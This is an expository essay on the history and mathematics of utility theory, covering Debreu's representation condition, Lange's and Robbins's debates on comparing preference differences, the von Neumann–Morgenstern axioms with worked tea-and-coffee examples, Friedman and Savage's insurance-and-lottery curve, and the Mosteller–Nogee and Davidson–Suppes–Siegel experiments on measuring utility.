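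In the 1950s, the French-born economist Gérard Debreu identified the condition that such rankings fail. Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, states it in terms of a countable set, one whose members can be put in a list. A complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set of options such that, whenever someone strictly prefers a to b, the set contains an option that ranks no higher than a and no lower than b. For the man with the bread and wine, an option between (x, 2) and (x, 1) must contain exactly x units of bread, so the set would need a separate member for every amount of bread, which is too many for a list.

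If bread comes only in whole loaves, the man's ranking has a utility function. With x loaves and y glasses of wine, x + y/(1 + y) represents the ranking, because the wine always adds less than one loaf would. Debreu also proved that a continuous ranking of bundles always has a utility function. When bread can be divided, the man's ranking is not continuous, since he prefers (1, 2) to (1, 1), but adding any amount of bread to (1, 1), however small, reverses this preference.

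The consumer is still easy to predict, because he spends all his money on bread at any prices. Any finite list of his purchases also passes Afriat's test, since the utility function x + εy fits the list when ε is positive and small enough. Passing the test therefore shows that a utility function can describe the purchases, but not that one can describe his whole ranking.

### Comparing one improvement with another

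Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, divide ordinalism into separate claims that people tend to treat as one. Two of these are that a utility function only represents preferences and that preferences only rank options. The conclusion that utility is ordinal requires both. Someone who accepts the first can still hold that some preferences are stronger than others, in which case utility numbers could represent the strength of preferences as well as their order.

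Pareto had assumed that people can compare changes in satisfaction, but in his *Manual* he set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. In 1934 the Polish economist Oskar Lange claimed that if a person can rank changes as well as options, her utility function is fixed up to positive affine transformations. According to Baccelli and Mongin, his proof sketch was unsound, but in 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt stated axioms for a ranking of changes and derived a utility function from them.

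For such a ranking to correspond to differences between numbers, it must satisfy more than completeness and transitivity. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, gives a set of conditions. If one change is better than another, then undoing the first must be worse than undoing the second. The ranking must also hold when successive changes are combined. If moving from milk to coffee is at least as good as moving from water to juice, and moving from coffee to tea is at least as good as moving from juice to cocoa, then moving from milk to tea must be at least as good as moving from water to cocoa.

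The debate about these comparisons gave "cardinal" its present meaning. Writers of the time also spoke of "measurable", "numerical" and "quantitative" utility, often without saying which transformations they would allow. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) traces the pair "ordinal" and "cardinal" to Hicks and Allen's 1934 article. But *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) notes that economists did not at first use "cardinal" for utility that is fixed up to positive affine transformations. In the 1930s they called such utility a "unique" measure. Samuelson still did so in 1937, but a year later he was using "ordinal" and "cardinal" freely. Moscati gives him a pivotal role in defining and popularising the modern concept. Cardinal utility in the modern sense entered economics only during the ordinalist period, between 1909 and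 1944.

### Why a finite ranking of differences is not enough

The British economist Lionel Robbins worried that he could make such comparisons himself. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* retells his example of preferring a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than a Holbein to a Munnings. Because "far" already hints at a ratio, we can drop it and suppose that Robbins can only say which of two improvements is larger.

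Utilities of 10 for the Rembrandt, 6 for the Holbein and 0 for the Munnings fit Robbins's comparisons. The step from Holbein to Rembrandt is 4, from Munnings to Holbein 6, and from Munnings to Rembrandt 10. Changing the Holbein's utility to 7 fits equally well, because the steps become 3, 7 and 10, which are in the same order of size. The two utility functions are not positive affine transformations of each other, since an affine transformation that leaves 0 and 10 unchanged leaves every other number unchanged too. Robbins's comparisons show only that the Holbein is more than halfway from the Munnings to the Rembrandt, so its utility on this scale could be any number between 5 and 10.

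More paintings would narrow the range. Suppose a painting is halfway between the Munnings and the Rembrandt, so that the step from the Munnings to it equals the step from it to the Rembrandt. Its utility is 5. A painting halfway between this one and the Rembrandt has a utility of 7.5, and one halfway between those two has a utility of 6.25. If Robbins prefers the Holbein to this last painting, the Holbein's utility cannot be 6, and if he prefers the last painting, it cannot be 7. Each further painting chosen this way halves the remaining range.

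A ranking of utility differences fixes their ratios if there are enough options to keep halving the differences. Measurement theorists call this kind of requirement a solvability condition. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, require a midpoint between any two options and an Archimedean condition, which ensures that no difference is infinitely small compared with another. No finite set of options can satisfy the midpoint requirement unless the person is indifferent between all of them. Suppes and Winet acknowledged that the six household appliances in their example were too few, and expected larger sets to come closer to satisfying it.

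To see why midpoints are enough when utility varies continuously, let u and v represent the same ranking of differences. They must agree about which option lies halfway between two others. So if v = F(u), then

F((s + t)/2) = (F(s) + F(t))/2

for any utility levels s and t. The only increasing functions with this property are those of the form F(s) = a·s + b with a > 0, which are the positive affine transformations. In the 1930s economists usually assumed that goods could be divided as finely as one liked, so Lange's conclusion was right for the consumers he had in mind. It is wrong for three paintings.

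### Can choices show which improvement is larger?

R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that Lange's new assumption "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". Evidence for it would have to come from a person's introspection or her answers to questions. How serious this objection is depends partly on whether preferences are anything more than patterns of choice. In a 1960s survey of utility theory, Fishburn noted that some behavioural scientists accept only choices, not what people say, as evidence of preference, though he did not take this view himself.

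Samuelson had an idea in 1937 for getting cardinal utility from behaviour, by watching how a person spreads her spending over time. Suppose that money saved this year earns 10 per cent interest, and that a woman decides to spend 100 this year and 110 next year. If she is content with this plan, the last unit she spends this year must be worth as much to her as the 1.1 units she could have next year instead. So

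u′(100) = 1.1·d·u′(110),

where u′ is marginal utility and d is the weight that next year's utility has in her plans. If d is 1, marginal utility is 10 per cent higher at 100 than at 110. If d is 1/1.1, it is the same at both. One can find d by looking for the interest rate at which she would spend the same amount in both years. Enough plans of this kind then give the ratios of her marginal utilities, and these fix u up to a positive affine transformation.

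But the calculation assumes that she maximises a weighted sum of the utilities of separate years. If a good year makes her discontented with an ordinary one, no such sum describes her. Fievet argues that Samuelson thought the set-up forced this cardinality on the person, and that he found the mental abilities it requires implausible. Samuelson (1938), in *The Numerical Representation of Ordered Classifications and the Concept of Utility*, worked out conditions under which a ranking of changes yields cardinal utility, but he remained sceptical that people meet them.

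Suppes and Winet described a more direct method. A housewife receives a toaster and a waxer, and must trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, Suppes and Winet conclude that the step from toaster to waffle iron is at least as large for her as the step from waxer to blender. They also described a version with money, in which a man would pay at least as much for one replacement as for the other. This version assumes that he would pay more for a larger improvement, but not that utility is proportional to money.

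As Suppes and Winet pointed out, the housewife is really choosing between two pairs, the waffle iron with the waxer and the toaster with the blender. Her choice shows which step is larger only if

u(waffle iron) + u(waxer) ≥ u(toaster) + u(blender)

correctly describes how she compares pairs. This is Jevons's assumption that the utilities of different goods add up. If she likes to have toast with something from the blender, she may trade away the waxer even though the blender, taken by itself, would be the smaller improvement. Suppes and Winet regarded the assumption as open to experimental test. Ten years later, however, Suppes and the psychologist Duncan Luce knew of no experiments that had used either method to measure differences in utility.

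Baccelli and Mongin defend the method against the worry that both trades might be for the worse, so that the experimenter has to force the housewife to make one. They reply that experimenters always put people in artificial situations and tell them what to do, and that swapping appliances is no stranger than choosing between lotteries. This seems right, but it doesn't justify the assumption about adding utilities, which the method mostly depends on.

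Even a perfect ranking of differences makes a utility function cardinal only if we choose to represent changes by subtraction. Suppose three options have utilities 0, 1 and 2, so the two steps between them are equal. We could instead assign them 1, 2 and 4 and represent each step by dividing the higher number by the lower. Both ratios are 2, so the steps are still equal. Baccelli and Mongin show that, in general, if u represents a ranking of changes by differences, then the exponential of u represents the same ranking by ratios. The choice between differences and ratios doesn't affect comparisons of strength of preference, because the same improvement is larger in both representations.

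### Measures between ordinal and cardinal

Robbins's comparisons contain more information than an ordinal function records, but less than a cardinal one does. One option is to use them directly, as Gerasimou (2026) does in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* for people dividing indivisible goods among themselves. He asks each person questions such as "Do you prefer a to b more than you prefer c to d?" and uses only the resulting ranking of preference differences. He considers this less demanding than cardinal utility, which requires people to have a "supernaturally high degree of precision". The number of steps his procedure needs grows only with the square of the number of goods.

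The economist Michael Mandler made a more general proposal in *Cardinality versus Ordinality* (2006), describing a person by a set of utility functions. For an ordinalist, the set contains every increasing transformation of a given function, and for a cardinalist only the positive affine ones. Using a larger set means assuming less about the person's psychology. Many sets lie between these two, and Mandler argues that some familiar assumptions in economics require only an intermediate set.

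His main example is diminishing marginal utility. Suppose we know only that a woman prefers more bread to less and that each further loaf adds less utility than the one before. The logarithm and the square root of the number of loaves both fit, but the square does not. So the set of functions that fit is smaller than the ordinalist's, but larger than the cardinalist's, because the logarithm and the square root are not affine transformations of each other.

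This intermediate information is enough to explain why indifference curves bend as Hicks and Allen assumed. Let a and b be two bundles that a person likes equally, and let u be any concave function that represents her preferences. Then

u(½a + ½b) ≥ ½u(a) + ½u(b) = u(a),

so she likes a mixture of the two at least as much as either. The argument works for every concave function in the set, and nobody has to decide which of them is correct. An ordinalist can of course assume the shape of the curves directly, as Hicks and Allen did, but that gives no reason for it.

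If a man ranks gambles by their average utility, as Bernoulli proposed, knowing that his utility function is strictly concave is enough to conclude that he should turn down a fair bet. How much he should pay to get out of one depends on the particular function.

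## Utility from choices between gambles, 1944 to 1958

If a person ranks gambles by their average utility, we can infer something about that person's utility function from what they would pay to get out of a bet. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reversed Bernoulli's procedure by deriving a person's utilities from their preferences between gambles. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had described a similar method in 1926.

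### Measuring coffee with a gamble

Ann likes tea best, then coffee, then milk. Let tea have utility 1 and milk utility 0. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are on the Celsius scale.

We can find the utility of coffee for Ann by offering her a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives her tea with probability p and otherwise milk. She will take the lottery if p is close to 1 and the coffee if p is close to 0. Suppose she is indifferent when p is 0.75. The expected utility of the lottery is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so coffee must have a utility of 0.75 too. Decision theorists call this procedure the standard gamble.

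The method also works for drinks outside the range from milk to tea. Suppose Ann likes cocoa even more than tea, and is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of cocoa or milk. Then half the utility of cocoa equals 1, so cocoa has a utility of 2. If she likes water less than milk, and is indifferent between milk for certain and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of tea and an 80 per cent chance of water, then 0 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × u(water), so water has a utility of −0.25.

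We can now predict choices that Ann has never faced. Suppose one lottery gives her an even chance of coffee or milk, and another gives her a 30 per cent chance of tea and a 70 per cent chance of milk. Their expected utilities are 0.375 and 0.30, so she should choose the first.

If the utility of coffee were 0.4 instead of 0.75, the numbers would still fit Ann's ranking of the drinks, but the chance of coffee would have an expected utility of only 0.20, and we would predict that she takes the chance of tea. Only 0.75 fits her indifference between coffee and the standard gamble.

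The method assumes that Ann follows the expected utility rule in order to find the utilities that the rule needs, which may look circular. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the method as applying the rule backwards, and defends it on the grounds that to measure anything we can't observe directly, we have to assume something about how it is related to what we can observe.

The assumption could also turn out to be false. Suppose Ann is indifferent between juice and an even chance of tea or milk, so that juice gets 0.5. The rule then implies that she is also indifferent between juice and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of coffee and a one-third chance of milk, because ⅔ × 0.75 = 0.5. If she is not, no utilities for these drinks make the rule fit all her preferences.

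### The axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for conditions on a person's preferences that guarantee the method works. They stated their axioms in 1944 and added the proof to the second edition of their book in 1947. Textbooks now use a simpler version. A ≽ B means that Ann weakly prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and otherwise C, where A and C may be drinks or further lotteries.

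| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Ann can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as an option between them. |
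| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0 | Adding the same chance of the same alternative to both options does not change which is better. |

The theorem also needs Ann to care only about the overall probabilities. An even chance of a ticket that itself gives an even chance of tea must be as good to her as a 25 per cent chance of tea, if she gets milk otherwise. *VNM expected utility theory* adds that she must know the probabilities and must not care what kind of device produces them. Someone who enjoys the spin of a roulette wheel gets something from the lottery besides its prizes. (Savage later dealt with unknown probabilities.)

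Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is acceptable. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (Ianovski, 2016) gives the example of someone who prefers £1,000,000 to £999,999, and either to a kick in the teeth. Few people would accept even a tiny chance of the kick for one more pound. Yet people may accept such risks without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many who say they would never risk their lives for 10 dollars would cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill, although a car might kill them.

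In 1952 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what follows without the continuity axiom. An agent in his theory ranks lotteries by one expected utility and uses a second only to break ties. *VNM expected utility theory* argues that the second utility makes little practical difference, because two lotteries rarely tie exactly on the first.

Independence is the most controversial of the axioms. Suppose Ann prefers coffee for certain to a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of milk. Now suppose she must choose between the coffee and the gamble before a friend tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she gets what she chose, and if it lands tails, she gets water either way. According to independence, she should still choose the coffee.

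In *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, Starmer (2004) reconstructs Samuelson's 1952 argument for this. If the coin lands tails, Ann's choice makes no difference, so she can choose as if it will land heads. She is then choosing between the coffee and the chance of tea. The water can't make the coffee better or worse, because she will never have both.

This is a real difference from the case of the housewife, whose appliances could affect each other's value because she would own them together.

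Samuelson was at first a severe critic of expected utility theory (Moscati 2016, *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*). According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), one sentence in a 1950 letter from the statistician Leonard Savage finally changed his mind. Savage wrote that any sane person would prefer one action to another if its consequences are never worse and are better in some possible event.

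Savage's principle is very plausible when the consequences are drinks. To get independence from it, though, we have to count lotteries as consequences too, since Ann may get a 70 per cent chance of tea on heads. Someone could accept the principle for final prizes but think that the value of a chance depends on the other risks that come with it. So the disagreement is about whether a chance of tea has a value of its own, as a cup of tea does.

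The shared alternative must also be the same outcome in both lotteries. In another of Ianovski's examples, a traveller prefers the Bahamas to the Alps, but either flight might take her to the Antarctic instead. She may sensibly book the Alps so that she will have warm clothes if that happens. This doesn't violate independence, because being in the Antarctic with ski clothes and being there with beach clothes are different outcomes. In the 1950s, experimenters tested whether people obey the axiom when the shared outcome really is the same.

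### Why the scale is unique

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as great an expected utility. The function is unique up to positive affine transformations.

To see why such a function exists, consider lotteries over drinks from milk to tea. By independence, a higher chance of tea instead of milk is always better. By continuity, each drink x is therefore exactly as good as a lottery with some probability u(x) of tea and milk otherwise. Now take a lottery that gives the drinks x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Independence lets us replace each drink with its standard gamble, one at a time, without making the lottery better or worse for Ann. In the end she can get only tea or milk, and her overall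 chance of tea is

p₁·u(x₁) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

This is the expected utility of the original lottery. She prefers a higher chance of tea, so she ranks lotteries by this number. If the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, a lottery is therefore exactly as good as one that gives the best prize with probability equal to the first lottery's expected utility, and the worst prize otherwise.

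For uniqueness, suppose the expected value of another function v also represents Ann's preferences. She is indifferent between x and a lottery with probability u(x) of tea and milk otherwise, so v must give them the same value:

v(x) = u(x)·v(tea) + (1 − u(x))·v(milk)
= [v(tea) − v(milk)]·u(x) + v(milk).

The term in square brackets is positive because Ann prefers tea to milk, so v has the form a·u + b with a > 0. Conversely, every function of this form gives the same ranking of lotteries as u. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so its expected value under v is a times its expected value under u, plus b.

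Comparing improvements among Robbins's three paintings showed only that the Holbein's utility was between 5 and 10, on a scale where the Munnings is 0 and the Rembrandt is 10. With lotteries, the same three paintings are enough to fix a cardinal scale. If Robbins would be indifferent between the Holbein and a 60 per cent chance of the Rembrandt with the Munnings otherwise, the Holbein's utility is 6. Varying the probability removes the need to find other paintings in between.

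### Why games need these numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed cardinal utility for their theory of games because a player sometimes does best by choosing at random. Suppose two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row's utility is 2 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and 0 if the coins differ. Column's utility is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ.

If the coins match, Column would have done better with the other side, and if they differ, Row would have. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the only equilibrium here is for both to randomise. As Ianovski explains, a player who randomises in equilibrium must be indifferent between the options she mixes. If one of them were better, she would always choose it.

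Let Column show heads with probability q. Row's expected utility is 2q from heads and 1 − q from tails. These are equal when

2q = 1 − q, so q = 1/3.

Now raise Row's utility for two heads from 2 to 3. Row still likes two heads best, two tails second and different coins least, but the condition becomes

3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4.

Column must therefore show heads less often, even though Row ranks the outcomes as before. Row's attitude to gambles has changed. When two heads had a utility of 2, Row was indifferent between two tails for certain and a gamble with a one-half chance of two heads and different coins otherwise. Now a one-third chance of two heads is enough. Row still shows heads half the time, as in the first game, because Row's strategy has to keep Column indifferent.

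A positive affine transformation doesn't change the equilibrium. If we multiply the original 2, 1 and 0 by 5 and add 1, Row's utilities are 11, 6 and 1. The condition is then 11q + (1 − q) = q + 6(1 − q), which again gives q = 1/3.

Some games can be solved using only each player's ordinal ranking of the outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other, and each gets a shorter sentence by informing, whatever the other does. Any utility numbers that preserve each prisoner's ranking give the same equilibrium, in which both inform.

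### What do the numbers measure?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern said they had practically defined numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", in a passage quoted in *Pinpointing Utility*. On this definition, utilities are whatever numbers make it valid to weight them by probability and average them, which implies nothing about satisfaction.

Many economists at first took the new utility function to represent more than choices between gambles. Moscati found that the early supporters of the theory, including Milton Friedman, Savage and Jacob Marschak, treated the function as interchangeable with the one that earlier economists had used for choices without risk. Samuelson and William Baumol, who rejected the theory, did the same.

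In *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), Friedman and Savage used expected utility to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. If the marginal utility of money always diminishes, nobody who maximises expected utility accepts even a fair bet. Alfred Marshall had concluded that people do not maximise utility when they take risks. Friedman and Savage argued that he could have given up diminishing marginal utility instead, since economists could explain riskless choices without it.

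Suppose a man has 100 and faces a 1 per cent chance of a fire that would leave him with 20. Insurance costs 1, although the average loss is only 0.8. On another occasion, with no risk of fire, someone offers him a ticket for 1 that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 900, which is 0.9 on average. Both offers are bad value in money. But let his utilities be 0 for a wealth of 20, 99.5 for 99, 100 for 100, and 1,000 for 999. With insurance he has 99.5, and without it

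0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99,

so he insures. With the lottery ticket he has

0.999 × 99.5 + 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 100.4,

which is more than 100, so he buys it. A unit of wealth adds about 1.26 to his utility on average between 20 and 99, 0.5 between 99 and 100, and 1 between 100 and 999. His utility function therefore gets flatter and then steeper again. Friedman and Savage's curve flattens once more at very high wealth, which helps explain why lotteries usually offer several large prizes instead of a single enormous one.

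They expected readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. They answered that people need only behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and that the hypothesis should be judged by its predictions about such choices, whatever people say or think they are doing.

This is a reasonable defence of a theory that predicts well, but in 1948 there was little direct evidence about how well it predicted. In a second paper, in 1952, Friedman and Savage argued that the appeal of the axioms was itself indirect evidence, because people who would not deliberately violate a principle probably don't violate it flagrantly in practice.

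Starmer objects that this argument infers what people do from what they approve of. That inference also requires that people rarely act against principles they accept, which needs its own evidence. A theory of how people make decisions might provide some, but the "as if" defence was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary. Starmer seems to be right, because Ann can agree that independence is sensible and still break it when she doesn't notice that it applies.

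Between 1952 and 1955, economists also redefined what it means to measure utility, according to STOREP's outline of Ivan Moscati's *Measuring Utility*. In *The Meaning of Utility Measurement* (1953), the economist Armen Alchian treated measurement as assigning numbers so that we can predict choices from them. On this view, saying that someone maximises utility means only that her choices are predictable from the size of the numbers. Robert Strotz, in *Cardinal Utility* (1953), likewise treated the choice of a scale as a convention, to be settled by what makes prediction simple.

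On this view, one can accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without treating satisfaction as a quantity, as Bentham and Jevons did. An ordinalist who doubts that satisfaction has a unit can still ask Ann which gambles she prefers.

Daniel Ellsberg made the separation explicit in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), which grew out of his undergraduate thesis. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit him with being the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the utility function. Older economists had wanted to measure satisfaction, which might require a person to compare improvements by introspection, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern observed choices between risky options. We can't assume that the two procedures give the same results.

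Suppose Ann says that moving from milk to coffee is as large an improvement for her as moving from coffee to tea. On a scale of satisfaction from 0 to 1, coffee then gets 0.5. Her VNM utility for coffee, which we found from her choices between lotteries, is 0.75. Both scales are cardinal, but they measure different things, so she hasn't contradicted herself. Her VNM utility for coffee may be higher because she dislikes the risk of ending up with milk.

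The two would agree if Ann ranked lotteries by their average satisfaction, as Bernoulli thought people should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the standard gamble as a way to measure strength of preference, but notes that this assumes she evaluates lotteries by their expected desirability. If she does, 0.75 measures how much she wants coffee compared with tea and milk. The theorem can't show that she does, because its axioms mention only preferences. The meaning of utility numbers is still "a controversial issue", according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*.

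Baumol's change of mind shows how much the dispute depended on this distinction. In *The Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Index* (1951), he criticised the theory as an ordinalist, objecting that the index might conflict with a person's own ranking of lotteries. By 1958 he thought the index had the more modest purpose of predicting how people rank lotteries. His article of that year, *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal*, as quoted by Econlib, says that the index is "just an ordinal measure" in the neoclassical economists' sense.

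### How a cardinal scale can represent an ordinal ranking

Baumol's remark is consistent with the index being unique up to positive affine transformations, because we could transform the numbers in two places, with different effects.

Ann's even chance of coffee or milk has an expected utility of 0.375, and her 30 per cent chance of tea has 0.30. Squaring these gives about 0.14 and 0.09, which are in the same order. Any increasing transformation of expected utility keeps this order. So expected utility, as a ranking of lotteries, is ordinal just as a ranking of drinks is.

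If we square the utilities of the drinks before averaging, tea stays at 1 and milk at 0, but coffee falls from 0.75 to about 0.56. The average for the chance of coffee is then about 0.28, less than the 0.30 for the chance of tea, so we would wrongly predict that Ann takes the chance of tea.

| | Even chance of coffee or milk | 30% chance of tea, otherwise milk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.375 | 0.30 |
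| Average first, then square | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Square first, then average | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The utilities are cardinal because we require the number for a lottery to be the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its prizes. Without this requirement, Ann's preferences between lotteries do not determine a cardinal scale. For example, we could give each drink the number e^u instead of u, which makes tea about 2.72, coffee 2.12 and milk 1. We would then rank lotteries by raising each prize's number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. This gives about 1.46 for the chance of coffee and 1.35 for the chance of tea. This rule always ranks lotteries as expected utility does, but coffee is now only 65 per cent of the way from milk to tea.

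There is still something cardinal about VNM utility, even though its scale depends on our choice to use averages. Length depends on a similar choice. We could give each rod the number e^x instead of its length x, and multiply the numbers when we lay rods end to end, but this doesn't make "twice as long" meaningless. We use addition for rods because it is simple, and once we have chosen it, we can learn something about the rods from the ratio of their lengths. Using averages for lotteries has the same advantage.

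In this case, the ratios describe which odds a person would accept. On Ann's scale, the step from milk to coffee is three times the step from coffee to tea, so she will give up a certain coffee for a gamble between tea and milk only if tea is at least three times as likely as milk. This statement about the ratio passes Suppes and Zinnes's test. But it is about risks, and we need further evidence to conclude anything about how much she enjoys the drinks.

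### Curved utility and satisfaction

A concave VNM utility function for money does not prove that each further euro brings less satisfaction, though it is often read that way. Suppose Carl's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money he has, and he ranks gambles by average satisfaction. Bea gets the same satisfaction from every euro, but she is cautious and ranks gambles by the average square root of her satisfaction. Both therefore rank gambles by the average square root of money, so they always make the same choices. For example, both are indifferent between 25 euros for certain and an even chance of 100 euros or nothing, because ½ × √100 = √25.

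Yet 25 euros gives Carl half as much satisfaction as 100 euros would, and gives Bea only a quarter as much. We couldn't tell them apart by any choice they made between gambles, but we might by asking whether going from 0 to 25 euros is as large an improvement as going from 25 to 100. Carl would say that it is, and Bea would say that it is only a third as large.

People can make the same mistake about lengths of life. *Pinpointing Utility* considers a gamble that has a 60 per cent chance of doubling a person's remaining lifespan and otherwise kills her. Suppose a woman with 30 years left turns it down. If death now has a utility of 0 and 60 more years a utility of 1, then 30 years must have a utility above 0.6, so the first 30 years add more utility than the next 30. She may still believe that the later years would be just as good as the earlier ones, but be unwilling to risk her life to get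 them.

Bea satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so their theorem gives her no reason to change. Some people will reply that she is making a mistake because a rational person maximises her average satisfaction. They may be right, but they need an argument beyond the theorem.

### "Risk aversion about utility"

Another mistake is to say that someone could maximise expected utility but, being averse to risk, should settle for less expected utility if it is safer. This counts her aversion to risk twice. *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of a person who won't risk 100 dollars for a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 dollars. All that follows is that

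u($100) > 0.1·u($1,000) + 0.9·u($0).

If u($0) is 0 and u($1,000) is 1, then u($100) must be above 0.1. Her caution is part of the reason it is that high.

A drink has a utility of 0.5 for Ann only if she is indifferent between it and an even chance of tea or milk. An adviser would therefore be wrong to tell her that such a drink is better for her than the gamble because it is safer and has the same expected utility. If she prefers the drink because it is safe, its utility is above 0.5, and the adviser has measured it wrongly.

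A person can be risk-averse about money, years of life or satisfaction, because we can describe these amounts without first asking which gambles she accepts. Bea, for example, is risk-averse about her satisfaction. Someone might also dislike a wide spread of outcomes in a way that violates independence, but then no VNM utility function represents her preferences, so she has no VNM utilities to be risk-averse about.

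## Testing whether the numbers predict choices, 1951 to 2007

Friedman and Savage wanted economists to judge expected utility theory by its predictions, and in 1948 they described a way to test them. An experimenter would work out a person's utilities from their choices among some gambles, then use those utilities to predict their choices among others. Their friend Frederick Mosteller, a statistician at Harvard, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran such an experiment.

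### Poker dice at Harvard

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) reported how ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen gambled with small amounts of real money. Each player received a dollar at the start of a session. The experimenters showed him a hand of poker dice, told him the odds of beating it, and named a prize between 2.5 cents and $5.07. He could refuse the bet or roll five dice. If he rolled, he won the prize for beating the hand and otherwise lost 5 cents.

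People sometimes accept an offer on one day and refuse it on another, so the experimenters counted a player as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. They gave no change a utility of 0 and the loss of 5 cents a utility of −1. If a player is indifferent to a bet that he wins with probability p, then

p·u(prize) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(prize) = (1 − p)/p.

When the chance of winning is one in six, for example, the prize that makes a player indifferent has a utility of 5. The experimenters used seven different hands to find the sums that had utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101 for each player. The sum with a utility of 5 would be 25 cents for a player whose utility was proportional to money, and more for a cautious player. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, reports that the students tended to be cautious and the Guardsmen tended to seek risk.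 One student answered so erratically that the experimenters could not find a utility curve for him.

The formula gives a utility to any prize that makes a player indifferent, so these numbers are not evidence for the theory. The test used more complicated bets, which offered a small prize for beating one hand and a larger prize for beating a second, stronger hand as well. Suppose a player has a 10 per cent chance of a prize with utility 5, a 30 per cent chance of a prize with utility 1, and a 60 per cent chance of losing 5 cents, which has utility −1. His expected utility is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the theory predicts that he will accept.

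Mosteller and Nogee wrote that such predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". They concluded that it was not unreasonable to think that people maximise expected utility. This is modest support, and Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) complained in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* that Mosteller and Nogee's article did not specify exactly what the predictions were.

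They also objected that the method assumed players judge chances correctly. Suppose a player is indifferent to a bet that gives him a one-in-six chance of winning 40 cents and otherwise loses him 5 cents. If losing 5 cents has a utility of −1, the formula gives 40 cents a utility of 5. But his utility may instead be proportional to money, which would give 40 cents a utility of 8, and he may treat the chance of winning as one in nine. The bet then balances too, because 1/9 × 8 = 8/9 × 1. His indifference gives one equation with two unknowns, the utility of 40 cents and the chance he assigns to winning, so it can't determine either.

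### Nonsense syllables at Stanford

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel designed an experiment to avoid this problem. In 1954 they hired nineteen male students for dull work such as stapling, then invited them to gamble with their two hours' pay of $2 instead.

The experimenters needed an event that each student considered equally likely to happen or not. They used a die with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because the students did not care, to within a cent, which syllable brought the better prize. With a coin, most students preferred to bet on one particular side.

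If two events are equally likely, their probabilities cancel out. A student is indifferent between "x or y" and "v or w", with the syllable deciding which amount he gets, when

u(x) + u(y) = u(v) + u(w).

Davidson and colleagues gave the loss of 4 cents a utility of −1 and the gain of 6 cents a utility of 1. They then looked for other amounts, one at a time:

- "6 cents or c" is as good as losing 4 cents for certain, so 1 + u(c) = −2 and u(c) = −3.
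- "d or c" is as good as "6 cents or −4 cents", so u(d) − 3 = 0 and u(d) = 3.
- "d or f" is as good as "6 cents or c", so 3 + u(f) = −2 and u(f) = −5.

The theory now predicts that the student will be indifferent between "6 cents or f" and "−4 cents or c", because 1 − 5 = −1 − 3. If he is not, the numbers do not measure utility on an interval scale. The experimenters also found an amount g with a utility of 5 and made further checks of this kind. They could find only a range for each amount, because they varied the offers by whole cents. Here are the ranges for two of the students, in cents.

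| Utility | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | −18 to −15 | −11 to −10 | −4 | 6 | 11 to 12 | 14 to 18 |
| Student 9 | −35 to −29 | −12 to −11 | −4 | 6 | 16 to 18 | 43 to 50 |

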